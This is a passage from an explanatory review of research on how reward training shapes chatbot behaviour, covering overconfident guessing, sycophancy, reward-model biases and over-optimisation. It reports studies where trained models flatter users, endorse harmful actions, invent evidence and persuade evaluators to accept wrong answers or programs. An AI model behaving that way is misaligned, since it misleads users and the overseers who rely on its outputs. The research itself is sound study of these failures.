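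The link is more direct in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the right-or-wrong score is itself the reward. Suppose a model asked for obscure dates gives a date half the time and otherwise says it doesn't know, and one in five of its dates is right. It can learn the right dates for the questions used in training. On new questions it can't tell its right dates from its wrong ones, so it may just become more willing to name a date. The average reward is 0.2 for naming a date and 0 for abstaining. By the reweighting formula given earlier, ideal training at pressure 4 would raise the share of replies that name a date from 50% to 69%, and the share that name a wrong date from 40% to 55%. With a penalty of 3 for errors, a pressure of only 1 would cut the share that name a date to 10%.

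This is a simplified picture of how the habit might spread to new questions, and real training could generalise differently.

### Calibration before and after post-training

If post-training teaches models to guess confidently, their confidence should become a worse guide to whether they are right. The best-known comparison of a model before and after post-training is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, whose plots Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the base model gave to the options A to D closely matched how often those options were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. However, the comparison covers one old model and uses internal probabilities that users don't see, and it doesn't show which reward made the match worse.

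*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B, from different stages of training. It measures confidence over the meanings of answers, so different wordings of the same answer count together. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained directly on preference comparisons, which was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that text prediction and supervised fine-tuning both use a "proper" loss, which a model minimises by giving its true probabilities, while preference training does not. Results from one model family are weak evidence, but they suggest that the miscalibration comes from preference training rather than from post-training in general.

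In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the confidence that a chatbot states in words or numbers. They made two copies of each answer from a public test set for reward models, then gave one copy a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other a random score from 0 to 3. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the confident copy, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse answer of a pair had the high score and the better answer had the low one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often.

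Chatbots trained on human preferences also stated higher confidence than the fine-tuned models they started from. In Leng and colleagues' own training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model generally improved accuracy but worsened calibration. This reward for sounding sure differs from the mechanism Kalai and colleagues describe, and the two could add up. However, the data used to train reward models rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the models' preference for high confidence may partly reflect how they handle unfamiliar text. Whether human raters also prefer confident answers and mark down hedged ones is a separate question.

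Right-or-wrong rewards provide a cleaner test because they involve no rater or reward model. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. They asked this model to state its confidence only during testing.

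Calibration error here is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of answers with similar stated confidence. On HotpotQA the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but accuracy also rose from 40% to 63%, and a more accurate model has less room to be overconfident. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed, from 53% to 54%, and the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

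In both cases the error after training equals the share of wrong answers (37% and 46%), which is what a model would get if it claimed complete certainty every time. Before training, the model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and afterwards it didn't distinguish them at all. The reward never depended on stated confidence, so the shift was a side effect of training for correctness.

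Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a similar shift in Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained. They trained it on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards and tested it on a mathematics competition. They measured confidence by the probabilities the model gave its own output. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. An error measure that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though accuracy improved.

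They also offer a proof that training only for correctness leads a model to put all its probability on a single response. This conclusion is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses also earns the full reward. Right-or-wrong rewards allow this collapse but don't require it, so the measured rise in confidence is better evidence than the proof.

Experiments that change the reward give more direct evidence that rewards shape confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares schemes in which the points for right and wrong answers depend on the confidence the model states. Schemes designed to favour overconfidence or underconfidence tended to have the intended effect. Damani and colleagues found that adding a reward for accurate confidence made calibration much better.

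A model can assign well-calibrated probabilities to its answers and still describe its confidence badly when asked. The good calibration in the GPT-4 plots and in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* concerns those probabilities. When Damani and colleagues asked their base model to state its confidence after reasoning, it was already badly overconfident, with an error of 0.53 on HotpotQA.

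### Abstention, users and search

A model that follows a 75% confidence threshold withholds every answer in which it has 70% confidence, though seven in ten of those would have been right. Someone trying to remember the name of a film would probably rather have the guess, while someone asking about a drug dose might not. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm of an error, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the user and the application. Stating a threshold allows the same model to guess more often in some applications than in others. Companies must still decide which threshold to use for the general public, and a company whose users dislike "I don't know" has a commercial reason to choose a low one.

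A model can also give a reply that is neither a guess nor a flat refusal. If it is unsure of Kalai's birthday, it could say "sometime in autumn", leave out the doubtful detail or ask a question. These replies are harder to score fairly than a date, and they don't fit the three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are incomplete, but argue that using three is better than using only right and wrong.

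Another objection is that some chatbots can search the web for facts missing from their training text. The general theorem still holds for these systems, but finding a reliable page makes them much better at telling valid statements from false ones, which lowers the minimum error rate. The estimate based on facts seen only once no longer applies directly, because it assumes that the model relies solely on its training text.

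Search does less to weaken the second part of the argument, because right-or-wrong scoring still favours a guess when a search finds nothing reliable. OpenAI adds in its post *Why language models hallucinate* that some questions have no available answer however well a model searches or reasons, so accuracy will never reach 100%. A model can avoid error on those questions only by abstaining.

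## Studies of what people and reward models prefer

Shapira and colleagues' theorems predict that agreement will grow if judges favour it, but researchers have to measure whether judges do favour it. The contractor who picked the wrong answer about antibiotics may not have noticed that it was wrong. She may have noticed but cared more about a kind reply than a correct one. Or she may like agreement, other things being equal, and would also pick the more agreeable of two correct replies.

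The remedy depends on why a rater prefers a false answer. More time or a medical reference would help a rater who misses errors, but not one who knowingly puts kindness first. Even if raters favor agreement only when choosing between equally accurate answers, a reward model can learn to reward agreement in false answers too. If agreeing with the user adds as much reward as being right, a false answer that agrees will tie with a correct one that doesn't, and a confident tone could break the tie.

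Whatever judges turn out to prefer, their preferences cannot show by themselves that training made chatbots sycophantic.

### What one set of comparisons rewards

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, has published a large set of comparisons in which people chose the more helpful of two answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed what made answers win in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or funnier, and which better matched the user's preferences, biases and beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when the other features were equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

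Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was preferred, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone was a better predictor. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%.

Optimisation can magnify an effect of this size. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24. If agreement had the full six-point effect, the share of agreeing answers would rise from 30% to 53% at a pressure of 4, according to the reweighting formula given earlier.

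Because the regression holds truthfulness constant, it mainly measures a preference for agreement between equally accurate answers. But GPT-4 labeled the answers, so a pair containing an error it missed would count as equally accurate. GPT-4 was also asked about preferences as well as beliefs, so a recipe without meat would count as matching a vegetarian's views. Some of the effect is therefore probably ordinary helpfulness.

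### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also tested pairs in which one answer was false. They collected 266 misconceptions, including "climate change is a hoax" and the belief that Georgia produces more peaches than any other US state. They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each misconception, a language model instructed to deceive the reader subtly wrote 4,096 supporting paragraphs, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

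The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred these paragraphs to a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. The bare correction gives no reasons, so the reward model may have preferred the paragraphs more for their length than for agreeing with the user. It usually preferred a correction that explained why the user was wrong, and chose the false paragraph almost half the time (45%) only for the hardest misconceptions.

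Even 45% may be too high. The hardest level contains only about 33 statements, and Sharma and colleagues accept that some of their misconceptions may be true. Any true ones would tend to be in that level, because Claude 2 would give them a high probability. One of its statements is that human diets are worse than they used to be because of processed and junk food, which is at least debatable. The researchers also selected the most persuasive false paragraphs without doing the same for the corrections, so the corrections were compared with more persuasive falsehoods than they would be in most training data.

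Crowd workers compared the same false paragraphs with the explained corrections, with five workers judging each pair. They mostly chose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers weren't acting as the mistaken user, so they had little reason to spare anyone's feelings, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up. Their wrong choices therefore probably reflect a failure to notice the error more than a preference for agreement. The experiment can't confirm this, because it asked workers which answer was better, not which one they believed.

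The reward model's mistakes look different. In a further test, it chose the answer it rated highest out of 4,096 from a deceptive model. Its picks were more truthful on average than that model's ordinary answers. But for the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks still supported the false belief, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge who takes a truthful answer whenever one is available. So in roughly half of its picks for these misconceptions, the reward model passed over a truthful answer.

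The 2023 reward model picked truthful answers somewhat more often when the researchers began the conversation with a request for factual accuracy. It could evidently tell some true answers from false ones but gave the difference too little weight without the request. This result is consistent with a preference for agreeable or persuasive answers over accurate ones, at least in this model.

### Confident wording and hedging

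An answer can also mislead a rater by sounding sure, whether or not it agrees with the user. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), people rated answers generated to vary in assertiveness and complexity, and marked the errors in them. They preferred the more assertive answers. Assertiveness also distorted how they marked errors, so asking raters to look for mistakes does not remove the influence of tone. In their overall ratings, people gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistencies.

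The distorted error marking is evidence that people miss errors in confident answers. This may partly explain the higher ratings, since someone who finds fewer mistakes in an answer has reason to think it is better. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* also offers some evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, but describes it as preliminary.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measures how the phrase introducing an answer affects how often people rely on it. People relied on the answer 96% of the time after "I am certain it's", 64% after "I believe it's" and 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Most of the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little, but the difference between 96% and 4% is far too large to be chance.

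Relying on confident wording is reasonable when the speaker is usually right when certain, but it becomes a problem when a model sounds certain regardless of its accuracy. Relying on an answer is also different from preferring it. A user may be grateful for a hedge because it tells her to check elsewhere, while a contractor who rates answers by whether she could act on them would mark it down. Instructions to raters may help, if Ouyang and colleagues are right that theirs led InstructGPT to give somewhat humbler answers.

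### Audits of current reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available reward models. Four are recent and score near the top of a standard benchmark for reward models, and the fifth is an older one based on the DeBERTa model. The tests mostly used questions with known answers, so the researchers could change an answer's wording without changing its accuracy.

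| Reward model | Chose a short correct solution over a wrong one | Chose a padded correct solution over a wrong one | Loss of accuracy when the correct answer was hedged | Agreed with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 50% | 84% | 9 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79% | 68% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85% | 71% | 23 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81% | 56% | 23 points | 58% |
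| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75% | 68% | 27 points | 31% |

The first two columns concern length. Fein and colleagues had a language model solve school mathematics problems, then rewrite its correct solutions at almost three times the length. The older reward model did no better than chance with the short solutions but chose the padded ones 84% of the time, apparently because it rewarded length. The developers of the newer reward models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models chose a wrong solution more often when the correct one was padded. Padding arguably makes a solution worse, but a padded correct solution is still better than a wrong one.

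This partly supports the design-artefact explanation, because developers identified a bias and altered it by changing the data. But they overcorrected, at least on mathematics. On a broader benchmark, all five reward models still tended to give longer answers higher rewards, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 for the four newer models and 0.61 for DeBERTa. Longer answers may often deserve higher rewards, so these correlations do not measure bias alone.

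To test hedging, the researchers compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". An ideal reward model that can do the task would score a correct answer slightly lower for the hedge but still above a wrong one. But hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the benchmark, scored a plainly stated wrong answer above a hedged correct one about 73% of the time.

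The penalty for hedging depended little on whether a reward model could identify the right answer. Even when Skywork-Llama-8B ranked a wrong answer above the right one, it scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version at least 87% of the time on every set of questions. AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception to the general pattern, usually scoring hedged wrong answers above plain wrong answers on one set.

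Leng and colleagues had already found that reward models favour high confidence scores, but this may have been because such scores are rare in training data and therefore unfamiliar to the models. That explanation is less likely for the newer result, because "I'm not entirely sure" is ordinary English. Fein and colleagues also labelled answers with "low", "medium" or "high" confidence. The label a reward model preferred was only weakly related to whether it had picked the right answer, with a correlation of 0.35 for the best of the five models and almost zero for DeBERTa.

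The last column of the table is the clearest evidence of a preference for agreement over accuracy. Fein and colleagues kept only questions for which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. Lack of knowledge alone therefore can't explain a switch to the wrong answer. The five models favored the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Shapira and colleagues reported a figure of 30 to 40% of prompts, but the two studies used different tests.

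These reward models often deferred to the user on multiple-choice questions that they had already got right, although deferring is sometimes sensible because users can have information that a model lacks. General instability may explain part of the effect in the DeBERTa model, which chose the right answer only 60% of the time when the user suggested it, even though the model had already ranked it first. The rate of deference also varied with the subject. Skywork-Llama-8B chose the user's wrong answer on 51% of mathematics questions but 12% of questions in a general-knowledge set.

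AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B are both built on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, yet one agreed with wrong suggestions almost twice as often as the other. Of the Skywork models based on Qwen, the larger agreed much less than the smaller, whereas Shapira and colleagues found no benefit from size. Design choices affect how strong the bias is. None of the three developers removed it, but results from five open reward models don't show that it can't be removed, and commercial models may differ.

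Some biases probably come from the reward models rather than the people whose choices they were trained on. The newer reward models in this audit preferred the first option in a list to the last, while DeBERTa preferred the last. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists other documented biases, including ones involving redundant whitespace and hallucinated supporting details. Raters are unlikely to care about whitespace, so a reward model that responds to it has probably picked up an accidental pattern in its data. A preference for hallucinated details would directly reward plausible falsehoods.

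These tests used short, artificial answers, whereas a real chatbot might write "I'm fairly confident, though dosages vary by country", which contains more information than a standard hedge. Fein and colleagues also did not study what a chatbot learns from such rewards, so their audit shows only what training could reinforce.

### Advice about one's own behaviour

People also ask chatbots questions that have no answer key, such as "Did I behave well?" In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues examined how often chatbots endorse what a user did and how people respond. They call this endorsement social sycophancy because a reply can affirm the user while rejecting the user's literal claim. For example, if a user says "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" disagrees with the statement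 but still reassures the user.

In their first study, they gave 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 11,587 prompts. They used a language model, whose judgements they had checked against people's, to classify the replies. On average, the 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because one of the human baselines was zero and a relative increase from zero is undefined.

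The three sets of prompts provide evidence of different strength. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 percentage points higher. Much of that endorsement may have been deserved. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was zero by construction. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

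For the advice requests and the harmful actions, these percentages cover only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. Such replies made up about 29% of a typical model's replies to the advice requests and 22% of its replies to the harmful actions. The 47% therefore does not mean that chatbots supported nearly half of all the harmful plans. The Reddit comparison also depends on one community's norms, though the result held when crowd workers supplied the baseline.

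Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In each dispute, the community had faulted the writer, but GPT-4o had supported them. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed the action or agreed with the community. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had.

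In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot was set to endorse users about as often as commercial systems do, and the other was set not to. The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing version in points on the rating scales, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two outcomes used scales from 1 to 7.

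| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
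| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Intention to return | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Endorsing replies affected people's judgement of themselves more than their opinion of the adviser. In the live chats, participants' belief that they were in the right rose by about 25% and their willingness to make amends fell by about 10%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the endorsing one. The effect persisted when replies had a neutral tone or were labelled as coming from an AI, although people rated replies lower when they believed an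 AI system had written them.

These experiments asked people to judge advice about themselves, so they resemble user feedback more closely than the crowd workers' comparisons did. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, much as a user does when clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI later named that kind of data as a likely contributor to an update that made its chatbot more flattering. The results don't show which reply someone would choose after seeing both. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The gap in ratings could therefore come from disliking criticism as much as from liking endorsement.

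In the imagined disputes, people gave higher ratings to a reply that sided with them against the community's verdict. This is as close as moral advice comes to a preference for agreement over accuracy. But the researchers did not tell participants the verdict, so they may not have realized they were in the wrong. The reply also made them surer that they were right, and anyone it persuaded would naturally consider it good advice. The live chats provide less evidence about accuracy, because nobody independently judged the conflicts and some participants may have been in the right.

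In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier research and criticised it for measuring sycophancy without evaluating how people perceive it. In the Science experiments, participants often described the endorsing chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the chatbots had only echoed their views. People can't mark an answer down for flattery they don't notice, even if they would dislike it once they did.

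Cheng and colleagues infer that optimising chatbots for immediate user satisfaction has probably already made them more affirming. Their participants' ratings make this plausible, but all 11 models they tested had finished training. They did not test the base versions of these models or train a model on such ratings.

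## Training experiments: does optimisation make answers convincing without making them correct?

Cheng and colleagues measured what people like and inferred what training on those preferences would teach a model. A more direct test is to train a model and track both the score that training rewards and a better measure of quality. If only the rewarded score rises, the model is learning to score well without giving better answers. The better measure is hard to obtain because the experiment needs many careful human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect.

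### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI used a model in place of human judges. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. The proxies approximated the gold model's preferences, as an ordinary reward model approximates those of human contractors. The researchers then optimised a chatbot's answers against a proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

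The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised chatbot and the one it started as. The gain in gold score then fits two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,\log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* are fitted to the measurements separately for each method. A larger *a* means a faster rise at the start, and a larger *b* means an earlier and steeper reversal. The best-of-N curve loses its whole gain at twice the distance at which quality peaked, and the reinforcement-learning curve at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond that point, the optimised chatbot scores lower on the gold standard than it did before optimisation, although its proxy score is higher than ever.

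For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on the number of answers drawn (it equals log N − (N − 1)/N), so it grows slowly. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the gains in standard deviations of the gold score are:

| Answers drawn | 4 | 16 | 148 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it with 60,000, so it correctly predicted results that hadn't been used to choose it. They found the reinforcement-learning formula by trying several, and it can't be right very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

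In these experiments, the penalty for drifting from the starting model did little except stop the training earlier, although developers rely on it to prevent this kind of decline. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far a chatbot moves towards exploiting its reward model but doesn't change the direction.

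### Why quality falls

Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline. If a proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then choosing answers with high proxy scores partly selects for noise. On average, only half of any gain in proxy score is real, but true quality still rises as long as the proxy score does.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse on the kinds of answers that optimisation produces. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on comparisons in which the longer answer was always better. It may go on rewarding length in answers far longer than any in those comparisons. They think errors of this type cause most of the decline. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of *b*, and the improvement was smooth, but the problem did not disappear at any size.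 A chatbot with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy about as much as one with 1.2 billion, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Optimising an imperfect reward doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every answer's true quality. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so best-of-N can't do any harm. The paper also cites an analysis in which true quality can improve throughout, decline immediately, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions. The average size of the error matters less than whether the error is larger in the answers that training favours.

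These curves also don't directly measure whether answers are true. The gold model learned from contractors' choices, so if the contractors tended to prefer the warm reply about five days of antibiotics, the gold model probably does too. In that case, a chatbot that learned to endorse such mistakes would improve its gold score. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They measured how badly a reward model copies its judge, but not the judge's own mistakes.

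### More comparisons and other kinds of judge

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used much larger models than earlier experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to test how far extra comparisons push back the peak. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. The best achievable gold score grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of that number, a quantity that rose by only 40% over this 500-fold increase.

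They also derive a limit that explains the slow growth:

$$\text{gain} \;\leq\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant. The best of that many random draws is only modestly better than the average one, and each further improvement requires multiplying the number of draws. Raising *K* by one without overshooting the peak therefore takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

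The proof assumes that comparisons reflect true quality, apart from random noise. In the experiments with noisy labels, about a third of the comparisons were wrong, and the slow growth persisted. More comparisons would not correct a preference for agreement that the judges share. Aouad and colleagues reweighted answers from an existing model or selected among them, without training a chatbot or using human raters.

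Quality also rises and then falls when developers train the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted them well. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse, which is evidence against length bias being the sole cause.

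Developers can also pause training periodically, collect comparisons of the chatbot's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that *k* such rounds add *b d* log *k* to the final gold score, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two. Wang and colleagues cite later work that found this pattern of slower over-optimisation and diminishing returns.

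Many developers now use a language model as the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared ordinary model judges with judges that reason at length before scoring. Chatbots trained with ordinary judges earned more and more reward while a stronger "gold" judge rated them lower and lower. Chatbots trained with reasoning judges scored very highly with the gold judge as well. Ordinary judges didn't match this result even when given marking criteria written by the gold judge. This suggests that better judges help, although the gold judge was also a language model, and the chatbots may have learned a style that both judges score highly.

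Rubrics, or written marking criteria, have the same weakness when used as the reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics improved on a different set of medical tasks until its score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps. By step 600 that score had fallen, while its score on the training rubrics had risen to 72%. A model trained on science rubrics fell 22 points from its peak on other science tasks.

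Most of these studies compare one model's judgements with another's. *Better Call Reward* (2026) is more informative about correctness because it tests a legal model on 320 questions with known answers. After reinforcement learning, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes, so its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became 86 words longer and used more citations and legal jargon. A score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum.

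Accuracy in that experiment had already dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, on a smaller set of 84 questions, so there was no sign of an initial improvement. The paper's subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", which suggests that some of the lost accuracy comes from avoiding a verdict rather than giving a false one. The score for legal style also doesn't measure whether anyone would believe the answers, which would have to be tested with human readers.

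### People judging answers against the clock

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. It used two tasks for which the researchers could establish the right answer independently.

Each question in the reading task concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the short pieces models divide text into) and had two answers to choose from, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The chatbot, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, had to choose an answer and argue for it. One version was trained with a reward model built for this task from people's judgements of similar arguments. Another was trained with a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and pick the better of two models' replies.

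In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote solutions to difficult problems that came with an average of 34 tests each. In a pilot study, people checking such programs wrote only two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as closely as people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

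They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could see the passage, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. The evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
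|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain that row's result. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first column, more than half of the evaluators' verdicts after training were wrong, which is worse than chance. If about half the answers were right, the evaluators must have approved wrong answers more often than right ones.

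Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions with both the original and the trained model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting less effort into checking the new answers. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions were more convincing afterwards. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. Before training, the model's wrong arguments were more likely to contradict themselves. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied on running tests. Its faulty programs often passed all the tests the evaluators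 wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it failed the first test the evaluator tried.

Wen and colleagues also rewarded models directly for true correctness. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. So how much reinforcement learning misleads people depends on what it rewards. However, the comparison makes the true reward look somewhat better than it should in the reading task, because that reward ignored the quality of the argument. The resulting explanations were unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure, which the researchers counted as not approving.

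### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the original code on the reading task with the general reward model. Reward again rose while accuracy slipped, but their trained chatbot gave the same letter (A or B) on about 98% of questions. The original team's starting model chose B 88.5% of the time.

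A reader who always answers B probably hasn't read the story, and here the code had cut each passage after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, it judged that 86 to 88% of the cut ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the chatbot's argument but none of the story, so it could not recognise an invented quotation. In most cases the chatbot could do little to increase its reward except argue more persuasively for a guess.

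Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper never mentions these restrictions. An appendix does leave the story out of the reward model's listed inputs, but it also leaves it out of the chatbot's, although the chatbot received part of it. Readers could hardly have worked out from that list what each model received.

They then ran a corrected version. They gave the full story to both the chatbot and the reward model, so they had to replace Llama 2, which can't process texts that long, with the newer Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts to make the chatbot reason before choosing an answer and to show the reward model which quotations really came from the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

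The researchers had made these changes together, so they also tested the new model and prompts with the story again cut short for the chatbot and withheld from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy didn't fall either, even though the information was still missing. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore have helped prevent the earlier decline, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking.

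The critique also defines failure more narrowly than the original paper. Chandna and colleagues say reward hacking occurs only if accuracy falls as reward rises, whereas Wen and colleagues claim that people approve more answers even though no more of them are correct. That claim can be true even if accuracy stays flat. Only human evaluators could show whether the arguments had become more misleading, and the critics did not repeat the human study.

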